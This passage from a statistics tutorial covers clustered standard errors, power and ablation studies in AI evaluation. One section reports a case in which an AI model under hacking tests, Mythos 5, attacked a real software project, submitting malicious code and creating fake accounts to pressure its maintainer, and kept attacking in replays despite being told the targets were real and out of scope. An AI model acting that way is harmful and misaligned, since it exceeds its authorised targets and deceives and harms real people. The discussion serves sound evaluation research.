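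An estimate of ρ should not include the effect under study. *Who Gets Named* compared prompts in different languages, with each prompt in only one language. In one comparison, estimating ρ across both languages together gave a design effect of 5.35, because this counted the difference between languages as variation between prompts. Estimating ρ within each language gave 3.83.

The same mistake can make a good AI judge look unreliable. If a judge rules on each answer ten times and always accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones, its verdicts on the same answer seem almost perfectly correlated, but only because the judge is accurate. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore calculates the design effect separately for correct and incorrect answers.

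### What forms clusters in practice

Miller measured the effect of clustering on three benchmarks with Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM includes each maths problem in several languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
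| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Squaring the ratio gives the design effect. DROP's 9,622 questions are worth about 1,030 independent ones, while RACE-H's 3,498 are worth about 2,900. RACE-H loses little because each passage has only three or four questions and they are weakly correlated. Miller concludes that the confidence intervals for reading comprehension in Meta's Llama 3 report are probably too narrow.

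Safety tests often generate many prompts from a few templates, so a model that resists one version of an attack will probably resist the others. Repeated responses to the same prompt are also correlated. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* cites Anthropic's Claude 2 model card, which reports that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 harmful prompts. On one of them, it failed in about half of the sampled responses. The card doesn't give the total number of bad responses, so readers can't calculate the failure rate per response.

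Agents that share an environment also form clusters, because a slow server or a broken tool affects them all. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) examines data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. The paper lists correlated runs as a possible source of bias in its estimates, and measures how much more similar runs are within a batch than across batches.

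An AI judge can also create a cluster. If five judges each grade a fifth of the outputs, a strict judge lowers the scores of its whole share, and clustering standard errors by judge would account for this. But if one judge grades everything, there is only one cluster, and no formula can estimate how much the scores would change with another judge. To measure that, the evaluator would have to regrade some outputs with other judges.

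### Choosing the level

Results often fit into several groupings at once. A run belongs to a task, the task to a family of similar tasks, and the family to a subject. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue that the right level for clustering depends on how the researcher chose the sample and how the treatment was assigned, whether by the researcher or by outside circumstances. They reject the common practice of checking which results are correlated and clustering by the largest group that shows a correlation.

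Clustering is necessary if the sample contains only some of the clusters that matter. If it contains all of them and the researcher sampled at random within them, correlation alone is not a reason to cluster. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in an earlier version of their paper with an artificial population of 10 million people in 100 clusters. A treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of the clusters and lowered it by 1 in the others, so its average effect was zero. They drew a random 1% of the population 10,000 times, with treatment assigned at random to individuals. The ordinary 95% intervals contained the true average effect 95% of the time. The clustered standard errors were about seven times as large, and the intervals based on them contained the true average effect every time.

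Those clustered intervals would have been right if the 100 clusters had been a random draw from 1,000. The data would look the same in both cases, so an analyst can't tell which case applies by comparing the two standard errors.

For an AI evaluation, this is the earlier choice between a fixed list of questions and a sample from a larger population. The standard error from 1,000 runs is 1.2 points if the ten tasks are the only ones that matter, and 9.6 points if they represent other tasks. Similarly, a company that tests 12 categories of harm need not cluster by category if its policy covers exactly those 12 and it sampled prompts at random within each. If the categories are examples of a wider range of misuse, it should cluster by category, and it then has only 12 clusters.

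Assigning a condition to whole clusters reduces the number of independent units in a comparison. Suppose an evaluator installs a monitoring tool in 10 of 20 simulated offices, each with 50 agents. The comparison has only 20 independent units, even though there are 1,000 agents, because anything peculiar about an office affects all 50 agents in it. Randomly assigning the tool to half of the agents in every office would cancel most of the effects of these peculiarities on the comparison.

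The appropriate standard error can lie between the ordinary and clustered ones. Abadie and colleagues analysed the link between college attendance and earnings for 2.6 million Americans in 52 regions. The standard error was 0.0012 without clustering and 0.0269 with clustering by region. The clustered figure was far too large because the sample covered every region. The ordinary one was too small because the effect of college varied between regions and attendance was not random. Their corrected method gave 0.0035.

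MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, take the more traditional view that the observed clusters represent a wider process. They warn that clustering at too fine a level causes many false positives, while clustering at too coarse a level loses power and can also cause some false positives if few clusters remain. One rule of thumb they discuss is to use whichever level gives the largest standard error. They also advise never clustering more finely than the level at which the treatment was assigned. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* clusters METR's data at a coarse level, resampling whole families of tasks to compute confidence intervals. The newer of the two data releases has 228 tasks and about 24,000 runs.

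Some groupings cross instead of nesting. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) combined 116 survey questions with up to 2,700 biographical profiles, so two results could be related because they shared a question or because they shared a profile. Two-way clustering calculates the variance with each grouping and subtracts the part that both count:

Var = Var_question + Var_profile − Var_(question and profile).

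The large effects of a profile's ideology remained significant after this correction, but several small effects of race and age did not.

### Clustering in paired comparisons

To compare two models on clustered questions, the analyst replaces each score with the difference between the models, d:

SE_paired, clustered = (1/n) √( Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j (d_i,c − d̄)(d_j,c − d̄) ).

Here j can equal i, so the sum includes the ordinary paired variance. The relevant correlation is now between differences, so a passage that is equally hard for both models no longer contributes, but a passage that gives one model a special advantage does.

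Suppose that model B matches model A on the 12 questions above, except for two that A got right and B missed. A's lead is 16.7 points, and the paired standard error without clustering is 10.8 points. If both misses are on passage 1, the clustered standard error is 14.4 points, because the whole difference comes from one passage. If one miss is on passage 1 and the other is on passage 2, the clustered standard error is 8.3 points.

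The last figure is lower than the unclustered one, so clustering doesn't always widen an interval. With only four passages this may be luck, but some tests produce negative correlations by design. Consider 50 pairs of mirrored questions, such as "Is A heavier than B?" and "Is B heavier than A?", and a model that tends to say yes. Suppose it gets exactly one question right in 40 pairs, both right in seven and both wrong in three. Its score is 54%, with an ordinary standard error of 5.0 points and a clustered one of 3.1. The correlation within pairs is −0.61 and the design effect is 0.39, so the 100 questions give about as much precision as 250 independent ones. Always using the larger standard error would discard this extra precision.

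Applying a design effect to the wrong comparison can also mislead. In *Who Gets Named*, all four models answered every prompt, so differences between prompts largely cancelled out in comparisons between models. This made the comparisons more precise, so multiplying their variance by the design effect of 5.9 would have understated their precision.

### A study with 468 pairs and 36 tasks

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (Lamberti, 2026) compares two ways of giving feedback to a model that edits code: a plain list of requested changes, and comments attached to the lines they concern, with each line quoted. Seven models each attempted 36 tasks 13 times with each kind of feedback, giving 468 pairs of runs per model.

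The correlation ρ between paired differences on the same task ranged from 0.11 to 0.95, depending on the model and the outcome. With 13 repeats the design effect is 1 + 12ρ, so it ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. For the length of Claude Sonnet's answers it was 10.3, so the 468 pairs gave about as much information as 45 independent pairs. For qwen3-coder's correctness it was 12.4, so they gave about as much as 38. One pair per task would have given 36 independent pairs, so the other 432 added almost no information about qwen3-coder's correctness.

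Before the main runs in June and July 2026, Lamberti used a pilot of 42 pairs to calculate how many were needed, treating every pair as independent. The calculation gave 55 pairs per model for one outcome and 92 runs per kind of feedback for another, so 468 seemed ample. It no longer applied when Lamberti later switched to the task as the unit of analysis, and no calculation had determined whether 36 tasks were enough.

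The revised analysis averages the 13 repeats on each task and tests the 36 differences. Four of the five models that ran on Lamberti's own computer still improved significantly, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Having few tasks was a clearer limitation in a follow-up with 18 tasks and three repeats, which tested the wording of the comments separately from their format. The wording appeared to raise qwen3-coder's success rate by 27.6 points, but the test could reliably detect only effects of about 35 points or more. Lamberti concludes that such an effect "can neither be shown nor ruled out".

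Even 36 may overstate the evidence for some purposes, because a single program generated 30 of the tasks and some pairs of scripts were nearly identical. Lamberti limits the conclusions to tasks that these templates can produce. If the conclusions were extended to programming tasks in general, most of the sample would belong to one cluster.

### Mixed-effects and Bayesian models

A mixed-effects model describes where the correlation comes from, while a clustered standard error only measures its effect. Mandujano Reyes adds a cluster term to the earlier equation for comparing several models:

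s_i,c,m = μ + α_m + u_c + δ_i,c + ε_i,c,m,

where u_c is how easy cluster c is, δ_i,c how easy the question is compared with others in its cluster, and ε the remaining noise. The software estimates the variance of each random part, so the analyst learns how much of the variation comes from passages and how much from individual questions. The same equation works for any number of models and for clusters of different sizes.

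If u_c has variance τ², any two questions in a cluster have a covariance of τ². Summing this covariance over all pairs gives, on average, the same total as the triple sum in Miller's formula. The methods can disagree when some passages have nearly identical questions and others have varied ones, because the mixed-effects model assumes one τ² for all passages and Miller's formula does not.

Fitting the model can also fail. In the first version of a simulation by Mandujano Reyes, the software sometimes estimated both variances as zero, which implies no clustering, even though the data were clustered. In the final simulation, the clustered standard errors were 1.4 to 2.1 times the ordinary ones, depending on how strong the clustering was.

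Hierarchical Bayesian models have the same structure but start with a probability distribution for each unknown quantity, including the variances. They can rule out an estimate of exactly zero for τ² and give a range of plausible values for it. They also pull each task's estimate towards the overall average. In the population of easy and hard tasks, a task's own pass rate over five runs gets a weight of about 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.15/5) = 0.75. If an agent passes one run in five on a task and 60% overall, the estimate for that task is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60% = 30%. With few clusters, however, the data provide little information about τ², and the results depend heavily on the starting assumptions.

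For one average or one difference, the clustered standard error is usually enough. Mixed-effects models are more useful for estimating results on individual tasks or separating several sources of noise, and checking one method against the other takes little effort. In Lamberti's main experiment, mixed-effects models led to the same decision as the task-level tests in all 26 comparisons, and across all three experiments they agreed in 80 of 89. Lamberti relied on the task-level tests because the mixed-effects models' assumptions about the noise did not hold.

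### Too few clusters

The clustered formula estimates the variance from the cluster totals, so with four passages it uses only four numbers. The estimate is very noisy and tends to be too low. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that tests with 11 to 20 clusters and a nominal false positive rate of 5% have an actual rate of 8% to 12%.

The simplest remedy is to multiply the variance by G / (G − 1), where G is the number of clusters, and replace 1.96 with a larger value from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. That value is 2.09 for 20 clusters, 2.26 for ten and 3.18 for four. In the example with four passages, the standard error rises from 18.6 to 21.5 points and the 95% interval becomes 50% plus or minus 68 points. This covers every possible score, whereas the ordinary formula gives 22% to 78%.

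MacKinnon and colleagues say that no number of clusters is always enough, although researchers often treat 50 as sufficient. The t-based method works fairly well with 20 clusters in favourable cases, but can fail with 200 in unfavourable ones. It is least reliable when one or two clusters are much larger than the rest, or when the treatment applies to very few clusters. In one simulation with 201 clusters, one of which contained half of the data, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% had an actual rate of nearly 50%. AI benchmarks can be similarly unbalanced. Nearly half of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from a single software project, Django, so clustering by project would be unreliable.

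MacKinnon and colleagues recommend checking almost every clustered result with the wild cluster bootstrap. To test whether a fix changed an agent's pass rate, the analyst adds up the before-and-after differences for each task. If the fix had no effect, each total would be about as likely to be positive as negative, so the software randomly keeps or flips the sign of each total. It then recalculates the average difference and divides it by its clustered standard error. After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is the share of repetitions in which this ratio is at least as far from zero as in the real data. The method corrects for much of the error in the clustered standard error because the same error affects the simulated ratios.

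The number of clusters still limits the wild cluster bootstrap. Five tasks allow only 32 patterns of signs, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, even if the fix helped on every task. With six tasks it is 2/64, or about 0.03. Lamberti used a similar sign-flipping test and therefore made no claims about single file sizes, which had six tasks each. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) also proves that the wild cluster bootstrap can fail when cluster sizes are extremely uneven.

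Another option is the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters instead of single questions. Chandrahas includes it in the evalci library. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of engineering design, ran one agent three times on each of 26 tasks and used a two-stage version that resampled the tasks and then the runs within each task. The interval was wider than one that ignored the choice of tasks. Resampling also needs a reasonable number of clusters, since it can only draw from the clusters the evaluator has.

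## Statistical power and ablation studies that find no effect

An ablation removes or disables one component of a system to see whether the system's behaviour changes. Safety researchers use ablations to look for the causes of misbehaviour, for example by deleting a sentence from an agent's instructions and counting how often the agent still misbehaves. They often find no statistically significant effect, which is called a null result. The sentence may have had no influence, or the test may have been too small to detect an influence that matters, in which case the null result is spurious. A power calculation shows how large an effect the test could have detected.

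Language researchers were slow to adopt power calculations. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed published experiments and concluded that underpowered ones were common. Several tasks in GLUE, then a popular benchmark, had too few questions to give adequate power for most comparisons with the best existing model. A typical translation test of 2,000 sentences had about 75% power to detect a one-point difference in BLEU, the standard translation score.

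### From the standard error to the sample size

Suppose systems A and B answer the same n questions, A giving K_A answers to each and B giving K_B. Miller writes ω² for the paired question noise, which is the variance across questions of x_A − x_B, and σ_A² and σ_B² for the average answer variances. The standard error of the difference is then

SE = √( (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n ).

The result is significant at the 5% level if the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is δ, the observed difference varies around δ, and in 80% of experiments it is larger than δ − 0.84 SE. For 80% power, this lower value must sit exactly at the threshold for significance, so δ − 0.84 SE = 1.96 SE. The minimum detectable effect is therefore

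δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × √( (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n ),

and solving for n gives the sample size:

n = 2.8² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

Halving the effect of interest quadruples the number of questions needed. Raising the power from 80% to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and requires 34% more questions. If the questions come in clusters, n must also grow by a factor equal to the design effect.

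Miller's first example has no answer noise and an ω² of 1/9, so detecting a 3-point difference takes 2.8² × (1/9) / 0.03², or 969 questions. Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The 1/9 comes from the paired example with the arithmetic error, and the correct value of 1/12 gives 727 questions. But real comparisons usually also have answer noise. By Wang's rule, two models that each score about 60% have a paired variance of 0.24 with one answer per question, so detecting a 3-point difference would take about 2,100 questions.

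In the other example, the benchmark has 198 questions and each model has an answer variance of 1/6. Miller calculates that increasing K from 1 to 10 for both models lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. With the corrected ω², the figures are 12.9 and 6.8. Even with unlimited answers per question, the minimum detectable effect would not fall below 5.7 points, unless the evaluator cares only about those 198 questions.

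### A safety ablation

Consider again the agent that misbehaves in 10% of runs of one scenario. Researchers suspect that a sentence in its instructions causes half of the misbehaviour, so that deleting it would lower the rate to 5%. They run the scenario n times with the sentence and n times without it. With a single scenario there is no question noise, and the two answer variances add up:

n = 2.8² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.05² ≈ 430 runs per arm.

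(An arm is one of the conditions that an experiment compares.) Smaller tests usually miss the effect:

| Runs per arm | Power to detect a fall from 10% to 5% |
|---|---|
| 50 | 16% |
| 100 | 27% |
| 200 | 48% |
| 430 | 80% |
| 580 | 90% |

The formula slightly overestimates power for the smallest test. An exact calculation for 50 runs gives 14%, the one-in-seven figure used in the first section.

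Using many scenarios and pairing them saves few runs here. Suppose the agent misbehaves 20% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the others, and that deleting the sentence halves the 20% rate. Then ω² is 0.0025, while the answer variances add up to 0.125. The researchers need about 400 scenarios with one run per arm, or about 47 scenarios with ten, so the total number of runs is similar. Spreading the runs over more scenarios is still worthwhile because the result then applies to more than one situation.

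### Floors, ceilings and training seeds

An ablation's effect is harder to detect when the baseline rate is close to 0% or 100%, because the same change in odds moves the rate less. Suppose removing a component halves the odds of misbehaviour. If the rate starts at 50%, it falls to 33%, and 130 runs per arm give 80% power. If it starts at 99%, it falls only to 98%, and 80% power takes about 2,400 runs per arm. A starting rate of 2% requires about as many.

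*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes an experiment with such a ceiling. It tested agents whose software tools sometimes return wrong data in the expected format, such as a negative price. A monitor attaches a note that says what looks wrong and lists other tools the agent could use. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, the note raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. On AppWorld, a test of agents that use everyday apps, the agent completed 25 of 32 tasks both with and without the note. Only seven tasks had failed without it, so a sign test would have given a significant result only if the note had rescued at least six of them and caused none of the other 25 to fail.

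When the component is part of a model's training, researchers often train one model with it and one without, then test both on many questions. But the training seed also changes the result, as Fraser and colleagues found. If seeds alone give the misbehaviour rate a standard deviation of 3 points, they give the difference between two models a standard deviation of 4.2 points. The minimum detectable effect is then at least 12 points, however many questions the models answer. Five training runs per arm would reduce it to about 6 points.

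Ignoring variation between seeds can also produce false positives. With one training run per arm, researchers cannot tell whether a difference comes from the seeds or from the component.

### Components that substitute for each other

Sometimes an ablation finds nothing because another component does the same job. Suppose an agent has two safeguards, a written warning and a filter on its actions:

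| Safeguards in place | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|
| Warning and filter | 5% |
| Warning only | 6% |
| Filter only | 6% |
| Neither | 25% |

Removing either the warning or the filter alone raises the misbehaviour rate by one percentage point. Detecting that increase would take about 8,200 runs per arm, so ablations of ordinary size would find no significant effect for either safeguard. A team that concluded both were useless and removed them would see misbehaviour rise fivefold.

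These nulls occur because removing one safeguard has little effect while the other is present, not because of noise. A larger test would only measure that small effect more precisely. Removing both safeguards in the same test would reveal their combined effect, and detecting the increase from 5% to 25% needs fewer than 50 runs per arm. The same pattern can hide a cause of misbehaviour if an agent has two reasons to misbehave and either is enough.

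### Why interactions need four times the sample

An interaction is the amount by which one component's effect changes when another component is present. In the example, removing the filter adds 19 points without the warning and 1 point with it, so the interaction is 18 points. An interaction this large is easy to detect, but most interactions are harder to detect than a main effect, which is a component's average effect over both settings of the other.

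Suppose N runs are split equally between the four combinations, and each run's score has variance V. The main effect of the filter compares the N/2 runs that have it with the N/2 that don't, so its variance is

V/(N/2) + V/(N/2) = 4V/N.

The interaction is a difference between two differences, so it uses four separate averages, each from N/4 runs. Its variance is

4 × V/(N/4) = 16V/N.

The standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many runs as detecting a main effect of the same size. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, it takes 16 times as many. A study designed with 80% power for a main effect has only about 29% power for an equally large interaction.

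Researchers often skip the interaction test and compare significance labels instead. In a follow-up on ToolMaze, Panthi and Abdelfattah removed the list of alternative tools from the note. Including the list raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's task completion rate by a significant 14.0 points (p = 0.039) and V4 Flash's by 8.8 points, which was not significant (p = 0.27). The difference between the two gains is 5.3 points, with a standard error of roughly 8.5, so these results are not evidence that the list helps Pro more than Flash, even though only Pro's gain was significant. Panthi and Abdelfattah avoid the mistake of comparing labels and base their conclusion on both models together, where the gain was 11.4 points (p = 0.028).

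### Calculating power after the results are in

After a null result, researchers sometimes calculate the test's power by treating the observed effect as the true one. This "observed power" adds no information, because it depends only on the p-value. If z is the observed effect divided by its standard error, the observed power is approximately the probability that a standard normal variable falls below |z| − 1.96. A p-value of 0.05 gives an observed power of 50%, and larger p-values give lower power, so any null result appears underpowered.

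The safety team in the earlier example counts five bad runs in 50 both before and after a fix, so its observed power is 5%, the false positive rate. Observed power would be the same if the team had counted 5,000 bad runs in 50,000 both times. Yet the larger test would almost certainly have detected a fall from 10% to 9%, while the smaller one would usually have missed a fall from 10% to 5%.

A valid power calculation should assume the smallest effect that would change a decision, and take only the noise or the base rate from the data. If that effect is a fall from the observed rate of 10% to 5%, 50 runs per arm would detect it about 15% of the time. This figure doesn't depend on the fix's observed effect. A non-inferiority test makes the smallest effect that matters part of the test.

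Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, try to distinguish small effects from tests that are too weak to detect them. They measured whether AI judges change their verdicts when the instructions are reworded. They also showed each judge the same wording twice, and subtracted the inconsistency they found there from the result. Across 25 judges and four tasks, 87 judge-task combinations were consistent enough to interpret. They treated any loss of agreement below 2 percentage points as too small to matter, and calculated a minimum detectable effect for each combination. In 36 of the 87, the observed effect was smaller than the minimum detectable effect, so they call these results "uninformative rather than null".

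They decline to call rewording harmless on a task about the relevance of search results, even though nine of 24 judges had estimates within 2 points of zero, because 13 of the 24 results were underpowered by their rule. Their caution is right, since a small estimate from an underpowered test is poor evidence of a small effect.

However, the rule shares a flaw with observed power because it depends on the observed effect, so two combinations with equally precise data can get different labels. An effect falls below its minimum detectable effect whenever it is less than 2.8 standard errors from zero, and many such effects are significant. The study's exploratory test found significant effects in 68 of the 87 combinations, so at least 17 of the 36 labeled "uninformative" were significant.

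Comparing the confidence interval with the 2-point threshold gives a better answer. On factual questions, the judge gemma-4-31b lost 1.2 points of agreement (confidence interval −3.2 to +0.4). On search results, deepseek-v4-pro gained 0.8 points (−0.4 to +2.2). Both changes are smaller than 2 points, but only the second interval rules out a loss of 2 points.

### Null controls in the tool-failure study

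Panthi and Abdelfattah also ran control experiments to find out which parts of their note matter. Several gave null results, and they used simulations to estimate what each could have detected:

| Comparison | Pairs | Observed effect (points) | 95% interval | Stated minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific description of the fault or a generic warning | 114 | −2.6 | −11.4 to 6.1 | 18 |
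| Warning on the faulty result or on a later one | 114 | +0.9 | −4.4 to 6.1 | 18 |
| Warning without the tool list or no warning | 114 | +0.9 | −6.1 to 7.9 | 18 |
| Automatic double-checking or none | 114 | +2.6 | −2.6 to 7.9 | 19 |
| Monitor on or off, with no faults | 114 | 0.0 | −5.3 to 5.3 | 17 |
| Note or no note, for inconsistent order totals | 50 | 0.0 | −16 to 16 | 23 |

The study concludes that its controls could not detect effects smaller than about 17 to 23 points and do not show that the conditions are equivalent. Studies rarely report this alongside their null results, and it is useful when they do. The note's main benefit on ToolMaze was 17 points, so a control could have missed a component responsible for most of it.

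For several of the controls, though, the published intervals are much narrower than the simulations suggest. When the researchers changed the timing of the warning, only 11 of the 114 pairs had different outcomes, six in one direction and five in the other. If about 5% of pairs flip each way by chance, a sign test with 114 pairs has 80% power for an effect of about 12 points, not 18. The simulations probably assumed that paired outcomes would disagree more often than they did. This recalculation assumes an effect size and takes only the rate of chance flips from the data, so it isn't observed power.

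The null result for timing is therefore fairly informative, because the interval excludes any benefit above about 6 points. The null result for inconsistent order totals is much weaker. With the note, nine of the 50 tasks changed from failure to success and nine others from success to failure, and the interval includes the note's overall 14-point gain in that retail test.

### Replaying an attack with more warnings

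A null result from a small test can still be strong evidence. In July 2026, Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, attacked a real software project while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the model's hacking skills. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Because the model had described the people it was attacking as simulated, AISI wanted to know whether clearer information would have stopped it.

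Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident from just before the model submitted the code. The model received a summary of its earlier work and continued for up to 50 turns with simulated tools and no internet access. The researchers added clarifications to the summary, for example that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people. They tested nine different numbers of clarifications, from 0 to 16, with 25 runs at each.

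The attack rate did not fall as the number of clarifications rose. With all 16, Mythos 5 attacked in 25 of 25 runs.

Before seeing the results, an evaluator might have thought 25 runs per level too few. Suppose the model always attacks when given no clarifications. An exact test comparing 25 runs without clarifications to 25 with them reaches significance only if at least six of the runs with clarifications contain no attack. The test has 80% power only if the clarifications lower the true attack rate to about 70%. Comparing the four lowest levels with the four highest would be more sensitive, because with 100 runs on each side the test could detect a fall from 100% to about 92%.

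The result itself gives a tighter limit on the size of the effect. If the true attack rate with 16 clarifications were below 86%, 25 attacks in 25 runs would occur less than 2.5% of the time, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 86% to 100%. Because the rate without the clarifications cannot exceed 100%, they are unlikely to have lowered it by more than 14 points. Sampling error is therefore not a plausible explanation for finding no effect, unless the effect that matters is smaller than 14 points.

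Other results from the replays support this reading. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, so the experiment could detect a large drop in the attack rate. The 16 clarifications also changed the model's answers to direct questions. Once the summary contained about four of them, the model usually said that the attack was harmful and out of scope. It could evidently use the information, but its actions did not change.

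The attack rate was still near its 100% ceiling, so the clarifications may have weakened the tendency to attack without visibly changing the rate. Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, was at the floor. It never attacked in the replays, so they can't show whether clarifications affect its behavior. All the runs started from the same incident, so the 14-point limit applies only to Mythos 5 in that situation.

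### Exaggerated effects in weak tests

Significant results from low-powered tests also tend to overstate the true effect. If the true rate of bad runs falls from 10% to 5% and each arm has 50 runs, the smallest significant fall is 8 percentage points, from four bad runs to none. The average significant fall is 13 points, more than two and a half times the true effect. With 430 runs per arm, it would be about 5.6 points.

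If researchers publish only their significant ablations, the literature will overstate how much the components matter. This can also make the next study too small. A team that saw a fall from 15% to 2% and assumed it was the true effect would calculate that a replication needs about 70 runs per arm. If the true fall is from 10% to 5%, that replication would have about 20% power. It would probably find no significant difference, and the team might wrongly conclude that the component has no effect.

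A result in *Outcome Monitors* shrank in a similar way when Panthi and Abdelfattah repeated the comparison on the same tasks. In the first run, attaching a warning and the tool list to every tool result raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's completed tasks from 12 to 20 of 57, a gain of 14.0 points (p = 0.039). In the second, the count rose only from 17 to 19, or 3.5 points (p = 0.77). Most of the change came from the arm without warnings, whose first score was apparently low by chance. For V4 Pro, the gain was 21 points both times.

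### The cost of testing many components

Ablation studies usually test several components. If ten components have no effect and the researchers run an independent test of each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the ten tests would need p < 0.005 to be significant.

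The correction raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 2.81. A test that had 80% power then has 50%, and restoring the 80% takes 70% more data. The example with the deleted sentence would need about 730 runs per arm instead of about 430. Correcting for more tests therefore makes each test miss more real effects, which is a serious problem when the purpose is to find a danger. The right correction was disputed in OpenAI's trial of whether its model helps people create biological threats.

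Holm's method has the same guarantee and loses less power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first failure. Bellibatlu and colleagues used it to test whether rewording costs judges more than 2 points of agreement on each of their four tasks:

| Task | p-value | Holm's threshold | Loss above 2 points established? |
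|---|---|---|---|
| Rating coherence | 0.0008 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| Checking facts | 0.0076 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| Choosing the better response | 0.0416 | 0.025 | No |
| Choosing the more relevant passage | 0.1055 | – | No |

The third result would have been significant on its own. Its estimated loss was 4.5 points, so failing to show that the loss exceeds 2 points is not evidence that the loss is small.

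The Benjamini–Hochberg method is a less strict option that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It suits an exploratory search in which the team will retest whatever it finds. Researchers can also name one or two main comparisons before the experiment and treat the rest as exploratory, so the main comparisons keep most of their power.

### Repeated looks at the data

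Evaluators often check the results as runs finish and stop when the difference becomes significant. Each additional check raises the probability of a false positive. If they test at the 5% level after each equal-sized batch of data, that probability is about 8% with two checks, 14% with five and 19% with ten.

Sequential tests allow early stopping by using stricter thresholds. Under a rule that Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977, a team that plans five checks stops if the difference exceeds 2.41 standard errors at any check. To keep 80% power, the maximum sample must be about 23% larger than for a single test, but the experiment ends early if the effect is large. Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, the threshold falls from 4.56 standard errors at the first of five checks to 2.04 at the last. This rule rarely stops an experiment at the start, but it adds only about 3% to the maximum sample.

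Stopping early because no effect has appeared carries the opposite risk, that of missing a real effect. Suppose a team plans 430 runs per arm but gives up if the first 50 in each arm show no improvement. If the change really cuts the misbehaviour rate from 10% to 5%, the team will abandon it about 22% of the time. The original power calculation should therefore include any rule for giving up, and the sample should be large enough to make up for the power that rule loses.

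## Small test sets and rare behaviours

The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent scores approximately follow a bell curve. The approximation is poor when there are few questions or when the rate is close to 0% or 100%.

If an agent misbehaves in one of 20 independent runs, the estimated rate is 5% and the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 20), or 4.9 points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, although a negative rate is impossible. If the agent never misbehaves, the formula gives a standard error of √(0 × 1 / 20) = 0 and an interval from 0% to 0%. Yet an agent that misbehaves 10% of the time would complete 20 runs without misbehaving about 12% of the time.

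With 20 or more runs, the normal-approximation interval always extends below zero if there are one to three failures, and always has zero width if there are none. Both problems arise because the formula calculates the standard error from the observed failure rate. More runs help only if they produce more failures.

### Three better intervals

The Wilson interval calculates the standard error separately for each possible true rate θ. It includes θ if the observed rate p̂ is within 1.96 of those standard errors:

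|p̂ − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ) / n).

Solving this for θ, with z = 1.96, gives the limits

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. It excludes a failure rate if, at that rate, the probability of seeing as few failures as were observed, or fewer, is below 2.5%, or if the probability of seeing as many, or more, is below 2.5%. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time for any number of runs, but it is often wider than necessary.

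The Beta-posterior interval is Bayesian and starts from the assumption that every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After k failures in n runs, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the interval covers its middle 95%. If that assumption is reasonable, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside the interval.

| Method | One failure in 20 runs | No failures in 20 runs |
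|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0% to 16.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.1% to 24.9% | 0% to 16.8% |
| Beta posterior | 1.2% to 23.8% | 0.1% to 16.1% |

The three better methods nearly agree. The Beta posterior's lower limit is above zero, at 0.1%, because the method always cuts 2.5% from each end of the distribution, so the limit is not evidence that the agent sometimes misbehaves. The method's prior is also a poor fit for rare behaviours, because it gives only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the rate is below 0.1%.

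### How often the usual interval misses

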